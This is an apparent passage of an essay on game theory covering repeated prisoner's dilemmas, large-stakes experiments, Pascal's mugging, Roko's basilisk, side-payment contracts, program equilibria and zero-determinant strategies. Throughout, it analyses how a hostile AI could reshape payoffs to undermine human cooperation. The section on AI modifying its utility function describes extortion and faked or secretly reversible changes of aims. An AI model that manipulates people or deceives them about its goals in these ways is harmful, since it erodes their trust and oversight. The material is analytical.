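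The rule applies to payoffs, which may not be proportional to money. Someone may not value winning a million pounds a thousand times as much as winning a thousand pounds.

### Temptation and patience

Suppose two people play the same dilemma round after round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the current one. It may be below 1 because the player is impatient or because the game may end. T, R and P are the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs.

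Steady cooperation is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation can last if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and therefore:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If players discount later rounds only because the game might end first, a 50% chance of another round is just enough to sustain cooperation. If an AI raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 101, the threshold rises to 98/100, or 0.98, and the game has to last 50 rounds on average instead of two.

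The sucker's payoff isn't in the formula because nobody gets it while both players follow the plan, but it matters once they doubt each other. Suppose there is a 60% chance of another round, and each player thinks the other will either follow the plan or always defect. With a sucker's payoff of 0, following the plan is worthwhile if the other player is at least 50% likely to follow it too. With a sucker's payoff of −100, that figure rises to 99%. An AI could destroy cooperation by lowering the sucker's payoff, without increasing the reward for defecting.

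An experiment by Martinez-Martinez and Normann also suggests that doubt about other players reduces cooperation. They varied the number of players in a repeated dilemma while keeping the patience threshold the same. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to players being less sure of what the others would do. People who doubt each other may do better to begin with less at stake. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) study a dilemma that people play twice, deciding how to divide the stakes between the rounds. The researchers assume that some people cooperate on principle with partners they trust. If so, a small first round lets players find out who those people are while risking little.

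A very high temptation payoff also lets two players gain by taking turns defecting. If that payoff is 101, each player gets 101 and 0 alternately, an average of 50.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, exclude such cases with a second condition, which goes back to Rapoport and Chammah (1965). It requires twice the reward to be more than the temptation and sucker's payoffs combined. The original payoffs meet this condition, since 6 is more than 5.

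Taking turns requires very little patience. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now and 101 in the next round, while a player who breaks the arrangement gets 1 in each round. The arrangement holds if 101d ≥ 1 + d, so the discount factor d only has to be at least 0.01. If the AI pays for the higher temptation out of its own funds, it also loses 96 in every round. Even in a single round, the players could let one of them defect and split the 101, if they could enforce the split.

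The AI can remove the benefit of taking turns by lowering the sucker's payoff as it raises the temptation. With a temptation of 101 and a sucker's payoff of −101, taking turns yields an average of 0, less than the 1 from joint defection, and steady cooperation still requires a d of at least 0.98. A designer that can only promise money can't lower the sucker's payoff.

### Lives and paperclips

Raising the stakes can turn a harmless situation into a dilemma if people's scruples stay the same. For example, the player from the first stag hunt has scruples that reduce the temptation payoff from 5 to 2. If the stakes double but the scruples still subtract 3, defecting on a cooperator yields 10 − 3 = 7 and cooperating yields 6, so the player now prefers to defect. The same happens at any multiple above 1.5. But if guilt grows in proportion to the harm, the game stays a stag hunt.

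In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the story of the two prisoners because most people don't want to go free at a partner's expense. His own version removes that reluctance. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can make only with the help of an agent from another universe, which cares only about how many paperclips exist there. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some.

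| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky expects readers to want to defect here even if the other agent cooperates, because cooperating would mean giving up a billion lives for two paperclips. But if both sides reason this way, a billion people die whom joint cooperation would have saved. Under the rescaling rule, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 on each side, so the billions of lives make defection feel right without changing the logic of the game.

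In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the numbers in a payoff matrix already include everything a player cares about, and that most textbooks say so. Yudkowsky answered that students won't absorb this from a story that doesn't fit the numbers. The two disagree more about teaching than about game theory. Another commenter worked out that two players who gave equal weight to both sides' outcomes could never be in a dilemma. They would rank all the outcomes alike, whereas in a dilemma one player's best outcome is the other's worst. Unselfish people can still be in a dilemma if they care about different things. For example, an AI could put two devoted parents in one by letting each protect their own child at the expense of the other parent's child.

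Users of LessWrong, an online forum, later debated a skewed version in which humans stand to lose billions of lives and the other side a handful of paperclips. Perhaps the side with little at stake should cooperate and let the other defect, expecting the same favour when the positions are reversed. Expressing this idea takes two matrices, because a single matrix has no common unit for the two players' payoffs. Suppose Row plays one dilemma with payoffs of 500, 300, 100 and 0 and another with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, while Column has the small stakes in the first and the large stakes in the second. Each player gets a total of 303 if both always cooperate, but 500 if each defects only where their own stakes are high.

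Critics objected that players who see only one game have no reason to believe that its mirror image exists. A hostile AI could prevent the mirror image from existing by always giving the high stakes to the same side.

### What people do when the stakes are large

Most experiments on the prisoner's dilemma involve a few dollars, so it is unclear how far intuitions from them apply to extreme stakes. Some of the best evidence on larger sums comes from the British television show *Golden Balls*, which van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler studied in *Split or Steal?* (2012). At the end of each episode, two finalists choose at the same time whether to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The jackpots in 287 episodes ranged from £2.85 to £100,150, with a median of £4,300, about eleven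 weeks' earnings for a typical British worker.

Of the 574 finalists, 52.8% cooperated by choosing to split, which is close to the cooperation rate in laboratory experiments. The rate was 73.4% for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45% for larger ones. It showed no clear further decline above £1,500, although a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a typical annual salary.

The show probably overstates how many people would cooperate in a strict dilemma. A finalist who expects the other to steal will get nothing either way, and so can look generous in front of millions of viewers without giving up any money. In a strict dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1.

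Contestants treated even £500 as a small sum, though it is far more than most experiments offer. Van den Assem and his co-authors call this "big peanuts". In the early episodes, doubling the largest jackpot contestants could have played for raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot unchanged. This effect faded in later episodes, when contestants could have learned from television what to expect.

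Comparisons also matter when the sums are small. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) describes an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues in which 162 Japanese students each played 30 dilemmas for stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Cooperation fell sharply as the stakes rose, even though 400 yen is only a few dollars. People may prefer to cooperate in the games where it costs them relatively little. If so, an AI could make people less cooperative in one game by also giving them many games with smaller stakes. But the evidence is mixed, and stakes had little effect on cooperation in an American show similar to *Golden Balls*.

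Polachek and colleagues also had language models play the yen games. ChatGPT-4.0 and DeepSeek-R1 defected most of the time whatever the stakes, and two other models cooperated slightly more when the stakes were higher. These models were poor substitutes for human subjects, though newer ones may be better.

Gächter and colleagues tested which gaps between payoffs matter most to real people by varying the gaps separately. In their largest experiment, 1,609 people recruited online each played one dilemma once, with a reward of 500 points for joint cooperation. About 59% cooperated when joint defection paid 200 points, compared with about 52% when it paid 400. Raising the temptation payoff from 600 to 800 had no significant effect, although it reduced cooperation among people who played several dilemmas in a row. If this pattern held at extreme stakes, an AI that wanted people to defect might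 do better to make joint defection fairly comfortable than to make it terrible. However, participants earned only about three dollars on average, so these results are weak evidence about extreme stakes.

On *Golden Balls*, finalists were also about 21 percentage points less likely to split if their opponent had tried to vote them off the show, though only 28 finalists were in that position. Finalists who explicitly promised to split were 31 points more likely to do so than those who didn't, but their opponents were no more likely to split with them. An AI would therefore find it easier to undermine cooperation between people who already had a grievance, and reassurance might not restore it.

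Large stakes don't make everyone selfish. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), people decided in advance what fraction of a lottery prize to give to charity. The fraction fell as the prize rose from 5 to 100 to 1,000, but people still gave away about 20% of the 1,000 prize, which was close to a month's salary for people their age. They had no opponent to fear, though, so the result may not apply to a prisoner's dilemma.

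### Offers too large to believe

In the hold-out example, when a player expects the other to hold out, the designer's promise of 10 works only if the player thinks the designer is more than 90% likely to pay. A larger promise needs less trust. The threshold falls to 1% for a promise of 900, and to one in a million for a promise of 9 million. By this arithmetic, a designer that hardly anyone believes could create a dilemma by promising a large enough amount.

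This is a case of Pascal's mugging, a problem for the idea that one should weigh outcomes by their probability. Yudkowsky first described a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. He claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 days and lose one, and he hands over the wallet. Everything in the story is finite, so doubts about infinite rewards, a standard objection to Pascal's wager about God, don't help him.

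Pascal tells the mugger that there is no upper limit to how much he can value an outcome. He could avoid being exploited by accepting a limit. If nothing could be worth more to him than a trillion happy days, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any reward would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day. But he would then barely care about improvements near the limit, however many people they helped. The limit also has to be low enough for the odds, since a limit of a trillion days wouldn't protect someone who thought the mugger had a one-in-a-million chance of being honest.

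Another reply is to believe larger promises less. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the conversation. Pascal sees perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting back ten times his money, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times his money, and the mugger doesn't object. This reply defeats the mugger only if belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If a promise ten times as large is a tenth as believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer.

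Hanson proposed a rule of this kind, called a leverage penalty. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could make people dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The objection is stronger when the promise comes from an AI rather than a man in an alley, since the AI might be able to keep some very large promises, whether or not people believed them. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own calculations. Pascal's decision depends on the difference between a chance of one in 10 quadrillion and one a thousand times smaller, which nobody can reliably tell apart.

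A policy of never giving in to blackmail can protect people from threats. As *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes, this works against the mugger who threatens but not against Bostrom's, who offers what looks like a good trade. The designer in the hold-out example also makes an offer, which can succeed even if only one person believes it. If Row takes the promise of 9 million seriously, giving in is dominant for Row. Column may think the promise is absurd, but will give in too if Column knows that Row believes it.

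### Roko's basilisk

According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested in 2010 that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't done enough to help create it. Fear of this punishment would give them a reason to help now. Roko meant this as an argument against building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, which would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully.

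Suppose for the moment that the AI would carry out the threat. The people it threatens are then in a game with one another. Say there are five of them, and the AI comes into existence only if at least three help. Helping costs 1, the punishment for not helping is 100, and nobody otherwise cares whether the AI exists. The table shows what one person gets:

| Helpers among the other four | Refusing | Helping |
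|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −100 | −1 |
| 4 | −100 | −1 |

Each person is better off helping only if at least three of the others help. In one equilibrium all five help and each loses 1, and in another nobody helps and nobody loses anything. This is a kind of stag hunt, in which the people are safe as long as they trust each other to refuse.

If they aren't sure, each must estimate the probability that the AI will come into existence without their help and then carry out the threat. Helping is worthwhile only if that probability is above 1%. If the punishment were a million, a probability above one in a million would be enough. The case would then be another Pascal's mugging, open to the same replies.

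A commenter on LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* observes that the AI can't exist unless humans cooperate to create it, but adds that an AI that also rewarded its builders would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. It wouldn't in this example, because an AI that never exists can't reward anyone. A reward above 1 would make it worthwhile to be the third helper, but a helper would still lose 1 when too few others helped. Refusing together remains an equilibrium because Roko's AI, unlike the attacker in the P + epsilon scheme, can't insure people against failure.

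Once the AI exists, punishing people can't make it exist any sooner, so carrying out the threat would use resources for no benefit. The threat fails for the same reason as the plans that subgame perfection rules out. Roko relied on a different theory of rational choice, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which agents take into account that others may have predicted their decisions. Two such agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if each knows exactly how the other decides. Roko argued that a later agent could blackmail an earlier one in the same way, if the earlier one knew precisely what the later one would do.

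Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows enough about any future AI to be in that position. Without such knowledge, people's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the AI punishes anyone, so the AI would do best to let them believe the threat and never carry it out. He also argued that people should refuse to respond to blackmail, which removes the reason to attempt it. And an AI that acted on humanity's considered values would be unlikely to torture people.

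Yudkowsky also deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. The ban drew attention to the idea and convinced many outsiders that the forum's users believed it, although most users had rejected it. In the five-person game, such a false impression could do harm, because people have reason to help only if they expect others to. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* acknowledges a consensus on LessWrong that such extortion doesn't work on humans, but finds the reasons given for it inconclusive.

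The objection that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people is weaker if its builders program it to punish them. The builders want help now, so they have something to gain from a threat they can't later withdraw. But the threat then comes from living people, and everyone else can try to stop them before they finish the system.

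## When players choose the payoffs of their own game

If an AI can put two people in a prisoner's dilemma by promising them money, they might get out of it by promising money to each other. In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase gave a general reason to expect this. He argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people whose actions affect one another should reach an efficient agreement, one that leaves no joint gain unclaimed. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players get 6 in total if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, so they have 4 to gain from a deal.

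Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000) examines this hope in a two-stage model. First, both players announce at the same time what side payments they will make to each other in each possible outcome. These promises are public and binding. The players then choose their actions. Nobody has private information and contracts cost nothing, so the model is about as favourable to Coase's argument as it could be. Payoffs in this model work like money, since players can transfer them to each other.

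Suppose each player promises the other 2.1 for cooperating. The dilemma becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| **Row defects** | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both players. Each gets 3, since the two payments cancel out.

But Row can do better by making different promises. Row promises to return the 2.1 if Row cooperates, which cancels Column's offer, and to pay Column 1.1 for cooperating.

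| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.9, 4.1 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Defection is dominant for Row again. Column expects this and cooperates, since cooperating gives Column 1.1 and defecting gives 1. Row gets 3.9 instead of 3, and Column gets 1.1 instead of 3. Column could use the same trick on Row, so the friendly promises aren't part of any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

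Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this dilemma it is 4, or as close to 4 as the player likes, which the player gets by defecting and promising the other player enough to cooperate. The two then get 5 between them, and the cooperator must receive at least the 1 that defecting would bring. A player can always cancel the other's promises and add new ones, so in a stable arrangement each player must get at least their solo payoff. But the two solo payoffs total 8, and the players never have more than 6 to share. So no definite pair of promises is stable, and in any equilibrium the players must randomize over what they promise.

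### Which dilemmas a deal can solve

Jackson and Wilkie show that a small change in the payoffs can save the deal. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, a player who wants to defect while the other cooperates must still pay the other just over 1, which leaves just under 3. Joint cooperation already gives each player 3, and neither can do better by making other promises.

In any symmetric dilemma, a player who wants to defect alone has to pay the other the difference between the punishment and sucker's payoffs. With T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs, this leaves the defector with T − (P − S). Jackson and Wilkie's conditions for stable cooperation then reduce to:

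T − R ≤ P − S

The deal works only if a player gains no more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these gains are 2 and 1, so the deal fails. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, both gains are 1 and the condition is met.

An AI that wanted to stop people from buying their way out of the dilemma would therefore have a reason to set the temptation at 5, although 4 would be enough to create it. Lowering the sucker's payoff would have the opposite effect. If it fell from 0 to −1, a player would have to pay just over 2 for the other's lone cooperation and would keep less than 3. A lower sucker's payoff protects the players' deal here, although in repeated play it undermines cooperation between people who doubt each other.

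Payments work better in Coase's own example, because only one party harms the other. Suppose a steel mill gains 3 by polluting and a nearby laundry loses 5. The laundry can pay the mill slightly more than 3 to stop. The mill doesn't care what the laundry does, so it has no reason to pay the laundry to do anything. Jackson and Wilkie confirm that the efficient outcome is stable in such cases. The trouble in the prisoner's dilemma arises because each player wants to influence the other.

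A successful deal can also harm outsiders. If two firms compete on price, each can promise to pay its rival half of the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price while the rival charges that price. Undercutting then brings no gain, so both firms keep the price high and customers pay more. Firms that compete on quantity can't reach such a deal in this model. Suppose production is free and the price is 10 minus the total quantity. The firms could make 25 in total by acting as a monopoly. But either firm could instead produce 6 and keep 20 after paying its rival 4 to produce nothing, which is as much as the rival could earn by producing. Each firm would therefore want at least 20 from the monopoly deal, and 25 isn't enough to give both of them that.

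### One player with the power to pay

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls it internal implementation when one of the players promises the payments. That player is a designing player rather than an outside designer. If only one player has this power, using it can raise or lower the players' total payoff.

In the original dilemma, if only Row can make promises, Row offers to pay Column 1.1 for cooperating, and Row defects. Row gets 3.9 and Column gets 1.1, both more than the 1 each would get without promises. If Column can make promises too, this outcome is no longer stable, because Column could secure almost 4.

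Geffner and colleagues give an example in which the same power reduces the total. Two drivers are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight. Row now promises to pay Column 20 if, and only if, that outcome occurs. If Column goes straight, Row would then get −19 by swerving and −10 by crashing, so going straight becomes dominant for Row. Column therefore has to swerve, which gives Row 2 instead of 1 and Column 0 instead of 2, and Row never pays the 20. Row's promise to pay Column works as a threat because it commits Row to going straight.

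When both players have this power, they can also lose a good equilibrium they already had. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's games, each player has three options. One pair of choices gives each player 2, a second gives Row 3 and Column nothing, and a third gives Column 3 and Row nothing. All other pairs give both players nothing. Without promises, the players can settle on 2 each, and neither gains by switching alone. But Row can promise to pay Column 3 if Row chooses anything other than the option that could bring Row 3. This commits Row to that option, and Row can then get Column to go along by promising a tiny payment. Row's solo payoff is therefore 3, and so is Column's. These add up to 6, but the best total in the game is 4, so 2 each is no longer an equilibrium when both players can make promises.

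### Better rules for making promises

Two people in a dilemma can protect their deal by bringing in a third person. Suppose Column promises to forfeit 3 if the two players make different choices. If the 3 would go to Row, the promise is useless, because Row can defect, pay Column just over 4 to cooperate anyway, and collect the 3. Row keeps almost 4, as before. If the 3 goes to a notary instead, Row still has to pay Column just over 4 but gets nothing back, and so keeps less than 1. When both players make this promise to the notary, they can cooperate, get 3 each and pay nothing.

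Jackson and Wilkie find that this kind of commitment makes the problem much easier with three or more players, even if the third has no other part in the game. The players can then support every equilibrium of the base game, as well as outcomes that are better for all of them than one of those equilibria. But this assumes that players act alone. If one of the two players and the notary can make a joint offer, they can cancel the other player's commitment, and the problem returns.

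Another remedy is to agree in advance to split everything evenly. The dilemma's payoffs then become 3 each for joint cooperation, 2.5 each if only one player defects and 1 each for joint defection. Since 3 is the highest payoff in the table, neither player can gain by promising more money. The difficulty is reaching the agreement. Jackson and Wilkie point out that the players would bargain over it knowing they could still make their own offers if the talks failed.

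Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, shows that a right to refuse payments isn't enough to protect players. If players announce their offers and refusals at the same time, Row can refuse Column's 2.1 instead of handing it back, which makes Row's trick even simpler. Column has agreed to accept money from Row and so still takes the 1.1. Yamada solves the problem by letting acceptance depend on what the other player offers. Column can announce that it will take Row's money only if Row has made the agreed promises, so Row can no longer buy Column's lone cooperation with a different offer.

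The order of offers may matter too. Jackson and Wilkie expected that letting players take turns would change little, as long as each could respond to the other. But *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers preserve some efficient equilibria that simultaneous offers destroy. This doesn't directly help in a prisoner's dilemma, because joint cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

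Geffner and colleagues propose a slower procedure. Over several rounds, the players promise to pay each other or destroy money, with a cap on how much each can promise per round. After each round, the procedure continues only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

Suppose the cap is 0.5, and in each round both players promise to destroy another 0.5 if they defect on a cooperator. After five rounds the dilemma has become a stag hunt:

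| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players then stop and cooperate. If Row tries earlier to pay Column to cooperate while Row defects, Row can offer only 0.5 at first, but Column needs more than 1. Column ends the procedure, both defect, and Row gets 1 instead of 3. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to step-by-step disarmament. They prove that, except in some unusual games, it can achieve any outcome that has the highest total payoff and makes everyone better off than in an existing equilibrium.

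The procedure makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Promises to destroy money may also be hard to believe. Jackson and Wilkie note that violent punishments usually hurt the punisher too, so after the game everyone may prefer to call them off. If Row had promised to burn 2.5 for defecting and then defected, both players would rather share the money, whereas a notary who was due to receive it would object to their sharing it.

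All these deals assume that enough money would change any player's choice. Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, models artificial agents that put a goal first and consider money only when choosing between outcomes that serve the goal equally well. In one example, which uses the matrix with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row's goal is joint defection, so no payment would persuade Row to cooperate. Two people could still use payments to escape a dilemma that such an AI created from outside the game, but a person playing against the AI could not.

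### Delegates

Players can also change the game by sending a delegate to play it. The delegate may want different things from the player who sent it, and the other player will respond to what the delegate wants. Jackson and Wilkie point out that choosing a delegate changes only the sender's own payoffs, whereas a side payment also changes the other player's.

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, suppose each player can send either a selfish delegate or one whose scruples lower its temptation payoff to 2. Two scrupulous delegates are in a stag hunt and can cooperate, so each player gets 3. If only one delegate is scrupulous, it expects betrayal, so both defect and each player gets 1, the same as with two selfish delegates. Sending a scrupulous delegate is therefore safe, as long as the delegates can see each other's real motives. If they can't, a selfish delegate posing as a scrupulous one will get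 5.

Delegates can also reduce the damage from a conflict even if nobody can predict how they will behave. Suppose two delegates can each insist or yield. If both yield, each player gets 1. If only one insists, that delegate's player gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both insist, they fight and each player loses 10. The players then agree to tell their delegates to choose exactly as they would have before, but to replace the fight with a token contest in which each player loses 1. Each player now does at least as well as before, however often both delegates insist. Game theorists call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

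The words "exactly as they would have before" are essential. In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each delegate insists with probability 1/11 and each side gets about 0.91 on average. If the delegates keep to those odds, the token contest raises the average to about 0.98. But if they respond to the smaller penalty for a clash, each will insist half the time, and the average falls to 0.5. An AI delegate might follow such an instruction more reliably than a person who knows that the contest is only a token one, but the players would need some way to check that it did.

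### An AI that changes its own aims

An AI might not need a delegate if it could change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI could have good reason to change its utility function, the rule that sets its payoff for each outcome. An agent normally has reason to protect this function, since a future self with different aims will do less for its present ones. But if others would treat the AI better after the change, it might achieve more of what it originally wanted.

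In a prisoner's dilemma, such a change can work like a conditional commitment. If an AI moves second and visibly comes to dislike betraying a cooperator, a person moving first can safely cooperate. Both then get 3 instead of 1, so the AI is better off even by its original payoffs.

The same ability can be used for extortion. Miller and colleagues consider two agents who have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80% can probably get $80, because the other will prefer $20 to nothing. If two ordinary agents would split the money equally, the choice of aims is a game in itself:

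| | Column keeps its aims | Column changes its aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps its aims** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Row changes its aims** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This game has the structure of the two drivers' game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent wants to change its desires if the other won't, and whichever visibly changes first gets $80. People can't rewrite their desires at will, so an AI that can do so would have an advantage over them. They might counter it with a binding agreement to refuse unequal splits.

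Miller and colleagues name two conditions that limit the argument. The AI has to care how others treat it, so one that was far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change. Others also have to be able to observe at least part of its utility function, but the AI would do better still if it could convince them of a change it hadn't made. It might also make a real change and hide a program that would later restore its old aims. Others would expect such deception and trust the AI less, which reduces what it can gain by changing. People who dealt with such an AI would therefore need evidence about how it works inside, since its statements and past behaviour could look the same whether or not it was deceiving them.

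### Choosing which AI to deploy

People already choose AI systems to negotiate for them, and these choices affect one another. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of system as a game that comes before the negotiation. In an invented example, Row picks either a strong, costly model or a cheap one. Column has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens Column's bargaining position. Four of the eight outcomes are enough to show the problem:

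| | Column: strong, no tool | Column: cheap, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **Row: cheap** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

This part of the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the cheap options are also dominant in the full version. Both sides pick them and get 3.90 each, although both would do better with strong models and no tool. The dilemma is an unintended result of what the models cost and how they affect the bargaining.

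Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform hosting the negotiation, should influence which systems people deploy. If the platform bans the tool, both sides still choose cheap models, but the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Row gets 4.62 and Column gets 3.85, which is slightly less than Column got before the ban. A platform could also recommend models and give vouchers to people who follow its advice, or promise payments that it never expects to make, as in the outsider's schemes described earlier.

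They also tested the idea on data from language models. Two people each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and the payoffs are the models' average results across many bargaining situations. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium has a total payoff of about 0.073. Limiting both people to selected models from one company raises the total by about 11%, but only if the platform also excludes one outdated model from that company. If that model stays available, there is another equilibrium with a lower total than if the platform had done nothing. Recommendations backed by vouchers raise the original total by about 30%, at a cost of about 10% of that total.

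Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets may sometimes correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can do harm, and they want research into when mediation is worthwhile. Their proposal also relies on the mediator's good intentions. The voucher scheme finds the recommendations and payments that produce the highest total payoff, and a hostile AI running the platform could use the same method to look for those that produce the lowest.

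### Who chooses the choosing game?

If players can choose their game, they might also choose the rules for choosing it. Suppose two people agree to make promises in small steps. Before they start, Row could offer Column money to raise the cap. Before that, they could negotiate over whether to allow such offers. Jackson and Wilkie acknowledge that one could add such stages to their model endlessly, and suggest looking for a level at which further contracts would make no difference. In the dilemma, further contracts make no difference once the players agree to split everything evenly, because no further promise can give either player more than 3.

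In the larger-game view, the formal answer is to write every stage into one game tree. Something outside the tree must then determine who can make promises, in what order they make them, and who enforces them. This is mostly the law for people, but it may be the software they run on for AI systems, in which case whoever controls that software would control the top level of the game.

In a model by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet that Jackson and Wilkie describe, players instead vote on an outcome that binds them once they all agree. With enough rounds of voting, they reach an efficient agreement. But this assumes that players can commit to actions as well as payments. If they could, a simple contract to cooperate would already solve the dilemma.

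A different approach avoids extra stages by letting commitments refer to one another, but such commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to charge whatever the other charges, any price fits both promises as long as they charge the same. Economists met this problem when they studied competing mechanisms, in which sellers each design rules of sale and want those rules to depend on their rivals' rules. Jackson and Wilkie cite work by Larry Epstein and Michael Peters that shows how hard it is even to prove that such a problem is well defined. They conjecture that contracts of this kind would leave the solo payoffs unchanged, and so wouldn't restore cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

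Computer programs can avoid this circularity. Suppose each player hands in a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Both hand in the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The programs only compare texts, so neither has to work out what the other will do. Both cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who hands in any other program will face a defector and get at most 1. This is called a program equilibrium, and it makes cooperation stable in a single round without payments or fines. It is also fragile, because one extra space in either text makes both programs defect.

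Programs succeed where side payments fail because they commit players to actions. They can also punish departures from any plan. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, and the other can hold them to 1 by defecting too. Any combination of payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player at least 1 can therefore be reached in a program equilibrium. The players could get 3 each, or they could get 1 each by handing in programs that always defect. In another equilibrium, Column's program always cooperates with Row's, while Row's defects two-thirds of the time. Row averages about 4.33 and Column averages 1. Column can't gain by handing in a different program, because Row's would then always defect.

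The players still have to settle on one of these equilibria. Geffner and colleagues face a similar problem with their step-by-step promises and suggest a default, such as an equal division of the gains. An AI that wrote both programs could choose the default, and neither person would gain by replacing their program if the other kept theirs.

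## Steering others through repeated play and learning

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an AI can control what another player earns through its own choices alone, without changing the payoffs or writing that player's program. Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division in this game until Press and Dyson (2012) described a class of strategies that can, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. These strategies respond only to the previous round, and each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

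### Fixing another player's score

Suppose Row and Column play the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma over and over, and Row uses the probabilities in this table:

| Previous round | Row's chance of cooperating next | Change in Row's cooperation | Column's payoff minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Only Row cooperated | 1/4 | −3/4 | 3 |
| Only Column cooperated | 1/2 | +1/2 | −2 |
| Both defected | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1 |

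The table's third column gives the change from Row's last move to Row's chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because Row's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. In every line, the change is −1/4 times the number in the last column, which is Column's payoff minus 2. That number must therefore average zero too, so Column averages 2 per round, whatever Column does.

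For example, if Column always cooperates, Row cooperates two-thirds of the time, so Column gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest. If Column always defects, Row cooperates a quarter of the time, so Column gets 5 in those rounds and 1 in the rest. Column averages 2 per round in both cases. Press and Dyson proved the general result using determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, and named these zero-determinant strategies. They also proved that Column gains nothing by remembering more of the game than Row does.

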